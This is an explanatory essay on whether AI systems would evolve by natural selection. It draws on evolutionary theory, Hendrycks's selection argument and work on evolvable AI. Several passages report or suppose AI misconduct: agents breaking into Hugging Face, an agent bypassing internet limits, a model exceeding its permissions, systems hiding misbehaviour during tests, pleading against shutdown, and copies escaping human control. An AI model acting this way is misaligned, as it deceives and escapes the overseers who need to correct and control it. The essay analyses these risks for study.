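# Would self-replicating AI systems evolve by natural selection?

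## What natural selection requires, and what is copied when an AI is copied

Natural selection is the process by which some variants in a population leave more copies or descendants than others, so that their traits become more common. Charles Darwin and Alfred Wallace proposed the idea in 1858, and Darwin used it to explain how species change and how an organ like the eye could arise without a designer. The process does not require living things. Scholars have since applied the idea to languages, business firms and scientific theories, and some have recently applied it to artificial intelligence (AI).

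AI systems are an obvious candidate for natural selection because they are software, and anyone who holds the files can run another copy. A system with enough skill and access could replicate itself. Some researchers expect AI systems to compete, vary and spread at different rates, and conclude that natural selection will shape them, perhaps against human interests. Others reply that developers test a system once and then copy it almost perfectly, which leaves selection no useful variation to act on. A third group accepts that AI systems undergo selection but thinks that people do the selecting, much as pigeon breeders do. The disagreement is partly about facts, but a surprising amount of it comes from different ideas of what selection needs in order to happen at all and what it needs in order to produce adaptations.

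Writers on AI also use evolution as an analogy for the training of a single model. They compare the way natural selection shaped the human brain over many generations with the way training shapes a model through many small adjustments, and infer, for example, that a model's abilities may leap ahead suddenly (a "sharp left turn"). Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, objects that human abilities leapt because culture allowed people to pass on learning that had previously died with each generation, and that AI training has no comparable bottleneck. His objection does not settle whether trained systems will spread at different rates and change as they spread.

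### Lewontin's conditions

Discussions of whether something evolves usually start from a short list by the geneticist Richard Lewontin. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three principles:

1. Individuals in a population differ in form, physiology or behaviour (variation).
2. Individuals that differ in these ways survive and reproduce at different rates (differential fitness).
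3. Parents and offspring are correlated in how much they contribute to later generations (inheritance).

He wrote that the population will evolve as long as these principles hold. The principles don't specify a mechanism of inheritance, so genes or teaching would satisfy them equally well. They also don't require scarcity. Two strains of bacteria in more broth than they can use still undergo selection if one divides faster than the other.

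Lewontin also described experiments by Spiegelman and his colleagues that involved no organisms. The experimenters put a single molecule of RNA into a mixture of its building blocks and a copying enzyme. Occasional copying mistakes produced mutants, and under some conditions the mutants multiplied faster than the original. When the mixture contained a substance that inhibits RNA synthesis, the original type doubled every 4.1 minutes and a resistant mutant doubled every 2.0 minutes. At those rates, the ratio of mutant to original grows about 1,400-fold in 41 minutes.

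In *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (2007), the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith found Lewontin's third principle too strict as stated. If tall individuals have more offspring than short ones and height runs in families, average height will rise in the next generation, even if height makes no difference to reproduction from then on. So it is enough that the trait passes to the offspring, and Lewontin himself later worded the principle that way. Heritable variation means differences that pass from individuals to their copies or successors.

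One of Godfrey-Smith's other cases applies directly to software. Every individual splits into two, but type A does so after one day and type B after two. Both types leave the same number of offspring per individual, but A doubles every day while B grows by a factor of about 1.41 a day, so A comes to dominate. Fitness therefore has to include the speed of reproduction as well as the number of offspring. For AI systems, fitness can mean the rate at which a variant gains copies or stays in use, relative to other variants.

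If a disease kills more of type B than of type A, the mix of the population changes even if nobody reproduces. Godfrey-Smith treats such culling as only part of evolution by natural selection. Similarly, a developer who trains ten candidate systems, tests them once and discards nine before release has applied an initial filter. Whether natural selection goes any further depends on what the survivor's copies do and how they differ.

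Godfrey-Smith also drops the requirement, which some authors include, that variation be random. Selection can act on an engineer's deliberate changes as well as random ones, although the engineer's purpose may then explain more of the outcome than selection does.

Theorists disagree about how exact inheritance must be for natural selection. Richard Dawkins built his account of evolution on the replicator, which he defined as anything in the universe that gets copied. This includes genes, computer files and the set of numbers that makes up an AI model. The philosopher David Hull also required a replicator to pass on its structure largely intact. Godfrey-Smith thinks any such absolute standard is a mistake, because offspring need only resemble their parents more than they resemble other members of the population. A degree of likeness that is enough in one population may therefore not be enough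 in another.

The three conditions are a rough guide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* collects cases in which a population meets them but does not change. For example, if each of two types spreads only while it is the rarer one, the population settles at a mixture. The philosopher Samir Okasha found a subtler problem. A trait can fail to spread even when parents with the trait have more offspring and offspring resemble their parents in it on average. Suppose cautious chatbots have more successors than bold ones. Caution may still not become more common if the cautious chatbots with many successors fail to pass it on, while those that pass it on faithfully have few. Okasha therefore requires a link between how many offspring a parent has and what those offspring are like.

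*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023), the best-known application of the three conditions to AI, argues that AI systems can easily meet them all. AI agents (systems that act with some independence) can differ in their goals and their ability to plan. New versions draw on the code, data or behaviour of older ones, and some are used more than others. Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, concludes that selection among AI systems is certain and that only its intensity is in doubt.

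This is a fair reading of the conditions, but they show only when selection occurs, not how strong it is. Hendrycks's own table of things that meet them includes car designs, musical genres and political parties, and he does not claim that all of these endanger anyone. Estimating the strength of selection requires some arithmetic.

### The Price equation and the replicator equation

The most general formula is the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970. It describes how the average value of any trait changes from one generation to the next:

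W ΔZ = Cov(wᵢ, zᵢ) + E(wᵢ Δzᵢ)

The symbols have these meanings:

- zᵢ is the value of the trait in individual number i. It might be a height, or simply 1 for individuals that have some feature and 0 for those that lack it.
- wᵢ is the fitness of that individual, meaning the number of offspring or copies it leaves. An individual that itself persists counts as one of them.
- W is the average of wᵢ over the population.
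- ΔZ is the change in the average value of the trait over one generation.
- Δzᵢ is the difference between the average trait value of individual i's offspring and its own value.
- Cov is the covariance, which is positive when individuals with more of the trait also tend to leave more offspring, negative in the reverse case, and zero when the two are unrelated.
- E is the average over the population.

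The first term on the right is the part of the change due to selection. The second is the part due to imperfect inheritance, and it is zero if every copy has exactly the same trait value as its original. The formula doesn't refer to genes, so people can apply it to software unchanged.

The replicator equation follows the shares of competing variants instead of the average of a trait. It assumes exact copying. With i now numbering variants rather than individuals, its version for separate generations is

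xᵢ′ = xᵢ wᵢ / W

where xᵢ is the present share of variant i in the population, xᵢ′ is its share one generation later, wᵢ is the factor by which it multiplies, and W is the average of these factors, each weighted by its variant's share. A variant gains ground if wᵢ is greater than W and loses ground if it is smaller. For copying that goes on continuously the equation becomes

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ (wᵢ − W)

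where dxᵢ/dt is the speed at which the share changes, and wᵢ and W are now growth rates per unit of time.

A small example shows the two formulas at work. Let 10% of a population belong to a fast type that grows by a factor of 1.1 each generation, and let the other 90% belong to a slow type that grows by a factor of 1.0, which is to say that it merely replaces itself. The average factor is

W = 0.1 × 1.1 + 0.9 × 1.0 = 1.01

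and the replicator equation gives the new share of the fast type as

0.1 × 1.1 / 1.01 = 0.1089

or about 10.9%. To get the same result from the Price equation, let z be 1 for the fast type and 0 for the slow type, so that the average of z is simply the fast type's share. A covariance is the average of the products minus the product of the averages:

Cov(w, z) = 0.1 × 1.1 × 1 − 1.01 × 0.1 = 0.009

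Copying is exact, so the second term is zero. Dividing by W gives ΔZ = 0.009 / 1.01 = 0.0089, a gain of just under 0.9 percentage points, which matches the earlier rise from 10% to 10.9%.

Now suppose a fraction m of the fast type's copies turn out slow. The second term becomes 0.1 × 1.1 × (−m), or −0.11m, and it cancels the selection term when m is about 0.082. If roughly one copy in twelve loses the advantage, the fast type stays at 10% indefinitely, even though it outperforms the slow type in every generation. This is why copying fidelity, or how exactly a copy reproduces its original, matters so much to the dispute over AI. It is measured in errors per bit for software and errors per base for DNA.

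With two types, the strength of selection depends on the covariance, which is the product of their shares multiplied by the difference in their fitness. In the same example, the covariance is 0.009 when the fast type makes up 10% of the population and 0.025 when it makes up half, at which point one generation adds about 2.4 percentage points to its share. The covariance approaches zero as either type nears extinction, so a population of almost identical systems responds slowly at first even when one variant has a real advantage.

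The fast type needs about 23 generations to reach half the population and about 46 to reach 90%. Reaching half takes a little over five months at one generation a week, and nearly six years at one every three months. Hendrycks expects that AIs could eventually go through many generations in a few minutes, and if that happened, even tiny differences in fitness would matter.

Both equations take the fitness values as given, and the 1.1 in the example is an assumption. Finding out whether an honest or a deceitful AI system gains more copies requires studying the actual conditions in which the systems spread.

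### One-step and cumulative selection

In the example, the fast type existed from the start, and selection only made it common. This is one-step selection, a change in the shares of variants that already exist. It can take one generation or fifty. The replicator equation has no term for new variants, but one-step selection involves none, so the equation describes it completely.

One-step selection can raise average fitness only up to a limit. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) derives this limit from the Price equation by taking fitness itself as the trait. Without mutation, average fitness rises in each generation by the variance in fitness (a measure of how much individuals differ) divided by the average fitness. This is a version of Fisher's fundamental theorem. Once only the fittest of the original variants is left, the variance is zero and average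 fitness stops rising. In the example, it stops at 1.1.

Cumulative selection continues past that point because new variants keep appearing, and each round starts from the variants that succeeded in the last. Darwin's explanation of the eye depends on this process. A patch of light-sensitive cells becomes an eye through a great many rounds of selection, each improving on the results of earlier ones.

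Cumulative selection is much more powerful than one-step selection. If a mechanism has 20 parts, and each has an even chance of being right in a randomly assembled variant, all 20 will be right in about one variant in a million. One-step selection can spread that variant only if it already exists. Cumulative selection can reach it from a much smaller population by keeping one improvement at a time, but only if each part brings some advantage before the rest are in place.

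Cumulative selection also depends on how accurate copying is. New variants never arise if copies are perfect and nobody alters them, but if copies are too poor, each improvement disappears before the next arrives. In Harris's account of the standard biological theory, when error rates are high, a very fit type whose slightly altered descendants do badly can lose to a less fit type whose altered descendants do nearly as well as their parents. Biologists call this the survival of the flattest, and experiments with viruses have confirmed it.

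Much of the argument about AI depends on which kind of selection a writer means, so two people can agree on every fact about a population of AI systems and still disagree about whether it "evolves". Lewontin's conditions cover both kinds, and Godfrey-Smith deliberately left them that broad. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky sets stricter conditions because he is asking about evolution that builds complex machinery. Others, including Harris, doubt that small random errors are the right picture for AI. In Harris's own model, AI systems design their successors.

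### The parts of a copied AI system

A working AI agent has several parts, and they behave quite differently when someone copies the agent.

| Part | What it is | Does it differ between two "identical" copies? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers, often many billions of them, that training has set and that determine how the model responds | No, unless someone retrains or compresses one copy |
| Surrounding program | The code that feeds the model its input, runs it again and again, and connects it to tools such as a web browser | Usually not at first; updates and local settings can separate them |
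| Instructions | Text that gives the system its role, its task and its limits | Often, since different users write different instructions |
| Stored memory | Notes, files and records of earlier work that the system can consult | Yes, as soon as the copies have done different work |

When people call two AI systems identical, they generally mean that the weights match, which a computer can check bit by bit. Two such systems may still behave very differently if, for example, one has been instructed to sell insurance and the other has spent a month repairing a company's software. Even when all four parts are the same, their answers can differ because most systems choose each word partly by chance. The copies may also run on different machines, with different accounts and budgets, but these are part of a copy's surroundings, as soil is part of a plant's.

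Only heritable differences can accumulate through selection, and whether a difference is heritable depends on what the next copy is made from. A company that serves a chatbot to the public normally starts every instance from the same master files. An instance may acquire useful notes as it works, but they are lost when the company shuts it down, and the next instance starts from the master files. Dawkins drew a similar distinction in biology, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Genes in the germ line can have descendants without limit, whereas copies of the same genes in a skin cell end when the body dies. An instance that starts from master files and passes nothing on to later instances is like the skin cell.

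If an agent instead copied itself by duplicating everything it had, including its memory and instructions, the copy would inherit its notes. The copy would then add its own, and any copy made from it would inherit both sets. The weights could be copied almost perfectly while the memory changed with every generation. An argument based on the exact copying of weights therefore does not automatically apply to the rest of the system. Anyone who argues from differences in memory still has to show that the memory is passed on and affects how often the system is copied.

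We must also choose what to count as an individual. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that claims about selection are arbitrary unless the population is properly defined first. An individual could be each running copy, in which case a generation might last minutes or hours. It could also be each released model, with the next model as its offspring. A generation then lasts months, and the offspring's weights may be entirely new. Hendrycks would still count this as inheritance, because developers reuse the designs, data and training methods that worked last time.

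## The case that competition between developers already selects AI systems

If the individuals are released models, selection happens largely in the market. Companies withdraw models that few people use and build on the ones that sell, and rivals imitate whatever works. Hendrycks argues that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, because competition weakens the safety measures that would otherwise decide which systems survive. He also argues that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. If he is right on both points, the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish, and people may have little control over what those systems do.

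Earlier arguments about dangerous AI often began with a flaw in the training of a single, very powerful system. Hendrycks's argument would still hold if developers found a perfect training method. If one company builds altruistic systems, another can build less altruistic ones that do better commercially, and the population of AI systems still shifts towards the less altruistic ones.

In his account of how this might happen, companies give their AI agents different goals and limits. One firm instructs its agent never to break the law, while a less scrupulous firm instructs its agent not to get caught. The second agent has all the first one's options plus illegal ones, so it gains an advantage wherever detection is unlikely. Competition also weakens supervision. After an agent has run a company's advertising for a year without needing correction, checking its work seems like a waste of money,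 and firms that keep checking lose business to firms that stop. Eventually AI systems take over the development of other AI systems, and the original designers' intentions matter less with each generation.

### Selfishness without intention

Hendrycks uses "selfish" as evolutionary biologists do, to describe the effects of behaviour and not its motives. Behaviour is selfish if it helps an individual spread its own information, often at the expense of others, and altruistic if it helps others spread theirs. An animal's information is its genes, while an AI system's could be its weights, code or design. A male lion that kills a rival's cubs is selfish in this sense, even if he feels no malice, because their mother is then ready to mate sooner and he can spread his genes.

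Under this definition, an AI system behaves selfishly if it puts a person out of work by taking over their job, even if it has no concept of a person. A chatbot also behaves selfishly if it pleads not to be switched off and this makes people keep it. Hendrycks also counts a system as selfish if it is generous to other AI systems but not to humans, because similar systems carry much of the same information.

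This broad definition makes the conclusion easier to reach but less alarming. Power looms spread at the expense of hand weavers, but people did not fear that looms would take over. The definition also covers behaviour people would welcome. Parents spread their own genes by caring for their children, and an AI system that actually protected its users might spread because they valued the protection. To conclude that systems that are "selfish" in this sense would cause a catastrophe, one must also show that the behaviour that spreads best is harmful and that the systems are capable enough to cause severe harm.

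Hendrycks expects deception and the pursuit of power to spread well, though he grants that selfishness doesn't always involve them. An agent might give away resources to create successors, or sacrifice itself for others like it. He also considers the mechanisms by which altruism evolves in nature and doubts that they would protect people:

- **Reciprocity** rewards those who help others and receive help in return. It would work only while humans had something to offer, and very capable systems might gain as little from cooperating with us as we do from cooperating with ravens.
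- **Kin selection** favours helping relatives when rb > c, where r is the relatedness of the two individuals, b is the benefit to the one who receives help and c is the cost to the helper. (Hendrycks states the inequality the wrong way round, but his conclusion doesn't depend on it.) Since r between humans and AI systems is close to zero, the systems would favour each other.
- **Group selection** favours groups whose members cooperate. Groups made up only of AI systems would beat mixed groups once humans no longer contributed anything.

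Hendrycks argues that we could rely on sufficiently intelligent systems to work out what is right and act on it only if three things were true: reason can discover moral truths, the true morality is good for humans, and the systems follow it when it conflicts with their other goals. He thinks each of these is possible but wouldn't bet on all three together.

### How AI meets the conditions

Hendrycks's reasons for thinking that AI systems easily meet Lewontin's conditions differ in strength from one condition to the next.

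He expects variation because there will be many AI systems, and he thinks it unlikely that a single one will go from incompetent to dominant almost overnight. An army and an advertising agency need different things from an AI agent, so each will adapt a general model to its own work. Variety also improves performance, since several models combined usually make fewer errors than one alone.

He prefers the word "retention" to "inheritance" because he doesn't think copying is necessary. He thinks reusing old designs and data is enough, even when progress is rapid, because each version needs to resemble only the one just before it.

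AI systems that are used more have higher fitness, so useful systems spread. Systems that only seem useful also spread, which Hendrycks considers dangerous. Developers often train a model by rewarding answers that human judges believe to be true. When the judges are mistaken, this training rewards the model for repeating their mistake. Hendrycks also compares a system that is easy to switch off with one so deeply embedded in a firm's daily operations that removing it would be expensive. The second will probably stay in use longer, even if its work is no better.

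His historical evidence is the decline of transparency. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, followed explicit rules that its engineers could inspect. AlphaZero, two decades later, learned chess by playing against itself, and nobody could inspect its reasoning in the same way. Large language models then acquired abilities that their own developers hadn't predicted. People accepted opaque systems because they performed better, although few wanted the opacity. This supports the premise that competition can override a safety property people value. However, the example shows researchers choosing between methods, and a system can be opaque without being selfish.

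The appendix to Hendrycks's paper gives a stricter version of the conditions, adapted from Godfrey-Smith. In a population with separate generations, the following are sufficient for a trait Z to evolve by natural selection:

1. Individuals differ in Z.
2. Z covaries with the quantity of information that individuals leave behind, and Z is part of the reason.
3. The differences can persist into later generations, without developmental bias.

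The causal requirement in the second condition excludes traits that spread only because they accompany a successful trait. Suppose the best model for writing code also happens to flatter its users. Flattery will become more common as programmers adopt the model, but it has been selected for only if the flattery itself wins users.

The third condition matters more for AI. A developmental bias is a systematic change in the trait as the next generation is made, and it appears in the second term of the Price equation. Safety training is such a bias if developers apply it to every new model. In the earlier example, the fast type had a 10% advantage. If that type is a deceptive model and training removes the deception from one successor in ten, deceptive models will still become rarer, whatever their present share. The three conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so such a bias doesn't show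 that selection has stopped. The outcome depends on whether selection or training is stronger.

Hendrycks doubts that training can reliably produce the behaviour developers want. Volkswagen fitted its cars with software that reduced emissions during official tests and allowed more pollution on the road. A capable AI system might also recognise a test and behave well until it was over. Developers would then remove the systems that misbehave openly and keep those that hide their misbehaviour.

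### Why he expects AI to evolve quickly

How much a population evolves depends more on the number of generations than on the number of years. Humans take nine months to produce a child and about twenty years to raise one, and the child inherits only half of each parent's genes, while a computer program can copy itself in full. Hendrycks imagines AI systems that modify their own code hundreds or thousands of times an hour, running on processors at least a million times faster than neurons. A system thinking a million times faster than a human would do about eleven and a half days of human thinking in one second.

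Fast processors don't shorten a generation, though, if some other step is slow, and a generation of released models still lasts months. The extreme speeds would require systems that revise themselves or build their successors without waiting for people, which Hendrycks expects at a later stage. In the meantime, he expects strong selection if systems adapt quickly, there are many different ones, or competition is intense.

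### Model families on public sites

Generations can be shorter outside the large companies. Many developers publish their models' weights on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing AI models. Anyone can download such a model, train it further on other data (fine-tuning) and publish the result, which others can modify in turn. In *Darwin's LLMs*, the blogger bturtel argues that natural selection is already at work here. Large language models (LLMs) form lineages that descend from a few base models, and a modified model keeps most of its parent's traits unless fine-tuning overwrites them. Developers choose which models to copy based on their size, speed and ability, and downloads per model range from zero to millions.

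bturtel argues that these models can evolve even though they need people and hardware to reproduce, since viruses need a host cell and still evolve faster than most cellular life. On this view, a pattern in the weights gets copied by making people more likely to copy the model that contains it. Patterns may also pass from one model to another through training data. Researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, found that a model with a preference for owls could pass it on to another model through data made up only of numbers.

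This is closer to a textbook population than the commercial market is, because the variants have parents and people can count the copies. Downloads are still a poor measure of fitness. A model with a million downloads has no descendants if nobody modifies it, and a famous publisher attracts downloads whatever the model's quality. *Darwin's LLMs* has no measurements showing that any behaviour has become more common along a lineage. People also do the selecting, which is why others call the process breeding.

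However, people can also get traits they didn't choose. A programmer who picks a model for its coding ability copies all of its weights, including any that produce behaviour the programmer never tested. Such behaviour is a passenger in the sense described above. It may become common without any selection in its favour, but that doesn't make any harm it causes less serious.

### Cowen's objection

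In *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, a 2023 post on Marginal Revolution, the economist Tyler Cowen objected that Hendrycks had offered verbal arguments where a model was needed. He pointed out that evolutionary biology and economics are full of suitable models and asked why someone who put the probability of doom above 80% hadn't built one. He also objected to Hendrycks's examples of bad incentives, including the story that people in colonial Delhi bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones, which Cowen thought was probably false.

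Cowen suggested two ingredients for a model. The first is that people, at least early on, will copy and recommend the AI systems that please them, as they did when they preferred GPT-4 to GPT-3.5. He doesn't look for ruthlessness when he hires an assistant and doubts that most people do, though some buyers may want a ruthless agent.

The second is the economics of principals and agents. A principal, such as an employer, often can't observe how hard an agent works but can tie the agent's reward to the results. If the agent is indifferent to risk, such a contract can in theory produce the same outcome as perfect supervision. An agent that dislikes risk will work too little, but will usually still do some work. If AI agents did no work, people might stop investing in them, and those agents would stop spreading. Applying this to AI requires saying what counts as a reward for an AI system, which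 Cowen's short post doesn't do.

Even a very small model shows what the dispute turns on. Suppose an honest system leaves one copy per generation. A system that cuts corners leaves 1 + b copies if nobody notices and none if somebody does, and the probability that somebody notices is p. The second system spreads faster if

(1 − p)(1 + b) > 1, or equivalently p < b / (1 + b)

If cutting corners brings a system 10% more copies (b), it is an advantage only while the chance of detection in each generation (p) is below about 9%. If it brings 50% more, the limit rises to one in three. In these terms, Cowen's first suggestion is that b is small, or even negative, because customers dislike ruthless assistants. Hendrycks expects capable systems to conceal what they do, which would make p small. Hendrycks estimates neither number, so Cowen's complaint is fair, though it doesn't show that Hendrycks's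 conclusion is false. Harris has since supplied a formal model, but it covers AI systems that design their successors, not customers choosing between products.

### The proposed countermeasures

Hendrycks doesn't regard the outcome as inevitable. He proposes several layers of protection and expects each to have flaws. Some apply to a single AI system. Developers could give it the objective of consulting a simulated "moral parliament", in which each ethical theory has delegates in proportion to how likely it is to be true. They could also add an artificial conscience, a separate module that reviews the actions an agent is considering and blocks immoral ones. Tools for inspecting a model's internal workings might catch deception that behavioural tests miss.

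Other proposals deal with groups of AI systems, since agents that each behave well can still produce a bad result together. Cooperating AI systems could join forces against any that try to seize power, an arrangement Hendrycks calls an AI Leviathan. It would fail if one system became stronger than all the others combined, and it would be disastrous if the cooperating systems turned on humans. Governments could regulate AI as strictly as aviation. Hendrycks also advises against granting AI systems rights for the next several decades, because rights would limit people's ability to decide which systems persist. Above all, he wants companies and countries to cooperate closely enough to end the competition between them.

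The replicator equation shows why he puts so much weight on cooperation. In its continuous form, the change in a system's share depends on the difference wᵢ − W. If a safety measure slows only one company's systems, it reduces their share. If it slows everyone's systems equally, it lowers wᵢ and W by the same amount and doesn't affect any system's share.

### How companies behaved in 2026

Hendrycks's first premise is partly a claim about companies, so their conduct can be evidence for or against it. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) argues that people have only "nominal influence" over which AI systems spread, and uses two companies as examples. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, began as a nonprofit in 2015 but adopted a structure that allowed limited profits in 2019 to raise money and keep up with richer rivals. Staff who cared strongly about safety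 left to found Anthropic, which later decided it also had to sell products. Commercial pressure clearly affected both decisions, although a company can become commercial without making its systems less safe.

A more direct test came in February 2026, when Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy. The original policy, published in September 2023, set out the safeguards the company would need before its models reached certain levels of ability. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that it also committed the company to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time. Version 3.0 removed that commitment. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

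Anthropic's revised *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives a reason much like Hendrycks's. If one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace. Anthropic therefore separates the measures it plans to take regardless of its rivals from the stronger measures it recommends for the whole industry, which it says it can't promise to follow alone. It makes some commitments that apply if it is confident that other relevant developers are taking the same precautions. A company would behave this way if it were willing to accept the burden of safety measures but not the competitive disadvantage.

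This is strong evidence that a safety-minded company takes competition into account, but it doesn't clearly show competition forcing a company to abandon safety. The policy says that the situation it describes hadn't yet arisen. Anthropic (2026) also gave other reasons in its announcement: its tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, the US federal government had done little about AI safety, and one company alone might be unable to achieve some of the strictest safeguards. The old pledge was also weaker than many people believed. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post written in a personal capacity, notes that earlier versions of the policy had warned that Anthropic might revise key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones.

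Later in 2026, both companies held back systems or training at some commercial cost. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI then paused, for two weeks, some of the training that prepares its latest models for release. In September, an agent got around the limits on its internet access during training. OpenAI then began a broader pause, which covered training, testing and other work in which its most capable models used tools, according to the Press Trust of India in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). In November, Anthropic paused the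 general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security work could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

These decisions are hard to reconcile with the claim by Hendrycks and colleagues that safety values "do not stand a chance against evolutionary pressures". The Astra case is especially relevant because it concerns a trait of the system itself. In internal tests, the model didn't reliably stay within its permissions, and OpenAI withheld it from the public. The company therefore selected against the kind of behaviour that Hendrycks expects competition to reward. It could do so only because it found the problem in testing, so the case is weak evidence about systems that conceal such behaviour. OpenAI's training pauses also followed embarrassing failures, and a company that would pause after an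 attack on an outside firm might not pause over a risk that nobody has seen.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, accepts that commercial rivalry causes a real "race to the bottom" but describes a "race to the top" that works against it. When recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He reports that those companies soon take more interest in the practice, and that customers sometimes have a similar effect. If he is right, the preferences of employees and customers are part of the environment in which AI systems compete, and safety can increase a system's fitness. His evidence is his own experience at a company that benefits from this account, and he doesn't measure how strong the effect is. He also doesn't rely on it alone, and in the same essay calls for legislation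 to control the pace of AI development.

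## The case that AI systems would evolve once their copying escapes human control

OpenAI could withhold GPT-6.1 Astra from the public because it controlled where the model ran. If an AI system could copy itself to machines outside its developer's control, withholding it would no longer stop it from spreading, and the variants that spread best would become common whether or not anybody wanted them. Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry consider this possibility in *Evolvable AI*, published in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences in April 2026. Müller studies how viruses evolve, Steels is an AI and robotics researcher, and Szathmáry is a theoretical biologist.

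### What makes an AI system evolvable

The paper's abstract, as reproduced by The Living Library, defines evolvable AI as AI systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution. In ordinary training, engineers choose a learning rule, which adjusts the weights. In an evolvable system, copies could also differ in their learning rules, the tools they can use or the number of machines they run on. A variant that learned faster or got installed in more places could leave more descendants.

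*Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, an article in The Brighter Side of News, describes researchers who look for multiplication, heredity, variation and selection in AI systems. These are much the same as Lewontin's conditions, with multiplication listed separately. AI systems meet them easily if a model counts as reproducing whenever developers fine-tune it, combine it with another model or reuse it. The researchers see two larger obstacles to evolution without people: AI systems can't yet maintain themselves, and developers' deployment rules still prevent open-ended evolution, which keeps producing new adaptations without a fixed limit.

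Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, turn the conditions into five properties that an inspector could look for:

- The system can copy itself or start new instances without a person's help.
- Changes to its prompts, memories, tools or code persist and can be inherited.
- Something produces new variants, such as rewriting, fine-tuning or merging.
- Some variants do better than others, whether in tests, in the market or at evading controls.
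- The system can act on the outside world through, for example, a web browser, rented computers or a robot.

They cite Continual Harness, in which an agent revises its own prompt, skills and memory during one long run, as an example of why such inspections are urgent. That agent has variation and persistence, but a single agent isn't yet a population. If someone started ten copies, let each revise itself for a month, and made the next ten from whichever did best, the copies would evolve, although a person would still be choosing among them.

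### Breeders and ecosystems

The paper's main distinction is between a breeder scenario, in which humans set the criteria for success and control which systems reproduce, and an ecosystem scenario, in which systems compete in an open environment without human control. In the ecosystem scenario, anything that helps a variant persist and spread adds to its fitness, including stealing computing time or evading safeguards.

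Promptbreeder is an example of the breeder scenario. It improves prompts, the written instructions given to a language model for a task. It scores a population of prompts on a set of problems, then has a language model rewrite the successful ones for the next round. This is cumulative selection, and it can produce results that nobody planned. AutoML-Zero, a related project, evolved short programs from basic mathematical operations and rediscovered some of the central ideas of machine learning. But the researchers chose the problems and the scoring, and the prompts could not copy themselves.

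The evidence offered for the ecosystem scenario includes Tierra, a digital world that the ecologist Tom Ray filled with self-copying programs more than 30 years ago. The programs competed for memory and processor time, and Ray set them no goal. Parasites soon evolved that skipped the resource-intensive steps of copying and took what they needed from neighbouring programs. The hosts evolved resistance, and other programs came to exploit the parasites. Cooperative groups appeared later, and cheats invaded them. In Avida, a later platform, experimenters kept each program in its own protected memory and rewarded it for solving logic problems. Conflict arose there too, and in experiments with hosts and parasites, programs repeatedly evolved more complex functions.

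These experiments are good evidence that parasitism and cheating can arise without intelligence or biology, and without anyone intending them. They are much weaker evidence about how likely AI systems are to reach the conditions in which this could happen, because the programs in Tierra could copy themselves from the start. A modern AI system would first have to acquire that ability and then escape the people who control its copying.

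Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think that breeding AI systems could itself lead to their copying escaping human control. Farmers have bred cows for thousands of years without losing control of them, because a cow that gives more milk is no better at getting out of the field. Developers, however, select AI systems for cognitive ability. The researchers expect this to make the systems both more able and more likely to deceive people and escape, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*. Their *Reply to Boudry* (2026) adds that deception gives a system leverage over humans, which it could use to gain further abilities, including the ability to reproduce with heritable variation. The philosopher Maarten Boudry, to whom they were replying, considers AI evolution closer to domestication.

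More intelligent systems would plausibly be better at escaping, but it is less clear whether they would also be more inclined to escape. Shepherds have bred border collies for both intelligence and obedience, and AI developers can likewise reject clever systems that disobey. But shepherds remained far more intelligent than their dogs, and developers may not keep that advantage over their systems.

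On how close the ecosystem scenario is, the original paper said that known agents couldn't fully replicate themselves, according to The Brighter Side of News. By July, Müller and colleagues were citing experiments in which AI systems had copied themselves, though they acknowledged that this was "not yet a consequence of evolution".

### Why digital evolution could be faster

AI systems can inherit acquired traits, which animals generally can't do through their genes. A blacksmith who develops strong arms at work doesn't pass them on to his children. Biologists call the inheritance of acquired traits Lamarckian, after Jean-Baptiste Lamarck. If every robot in a lineage can spend 100 hours learning and passes on everything it has learned, the fiftieth generation could have 5,000 hours of learning to draw on. It would have only 100 hours if each robot's learning disappeared with it.

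*Enhancing robot evolution through Lamarckian principles*, which predates *Evolvable AI*, describes what the inheritance of acquired traits requires in robots that a program builds from a digital genotype. The genotype determines the robot's controller, and there must be a way to translate what the controller learns back into the genotype. This translation is hard to design when the robots' bodies evolve as well. It can be much simpler for a language model, because the trained weights and stored notes are already files that a new copy can start from. Mistakes and bad habits can also pass to the next generation, so the inheritance of acquired traits speeds up change without ensuring improvement.

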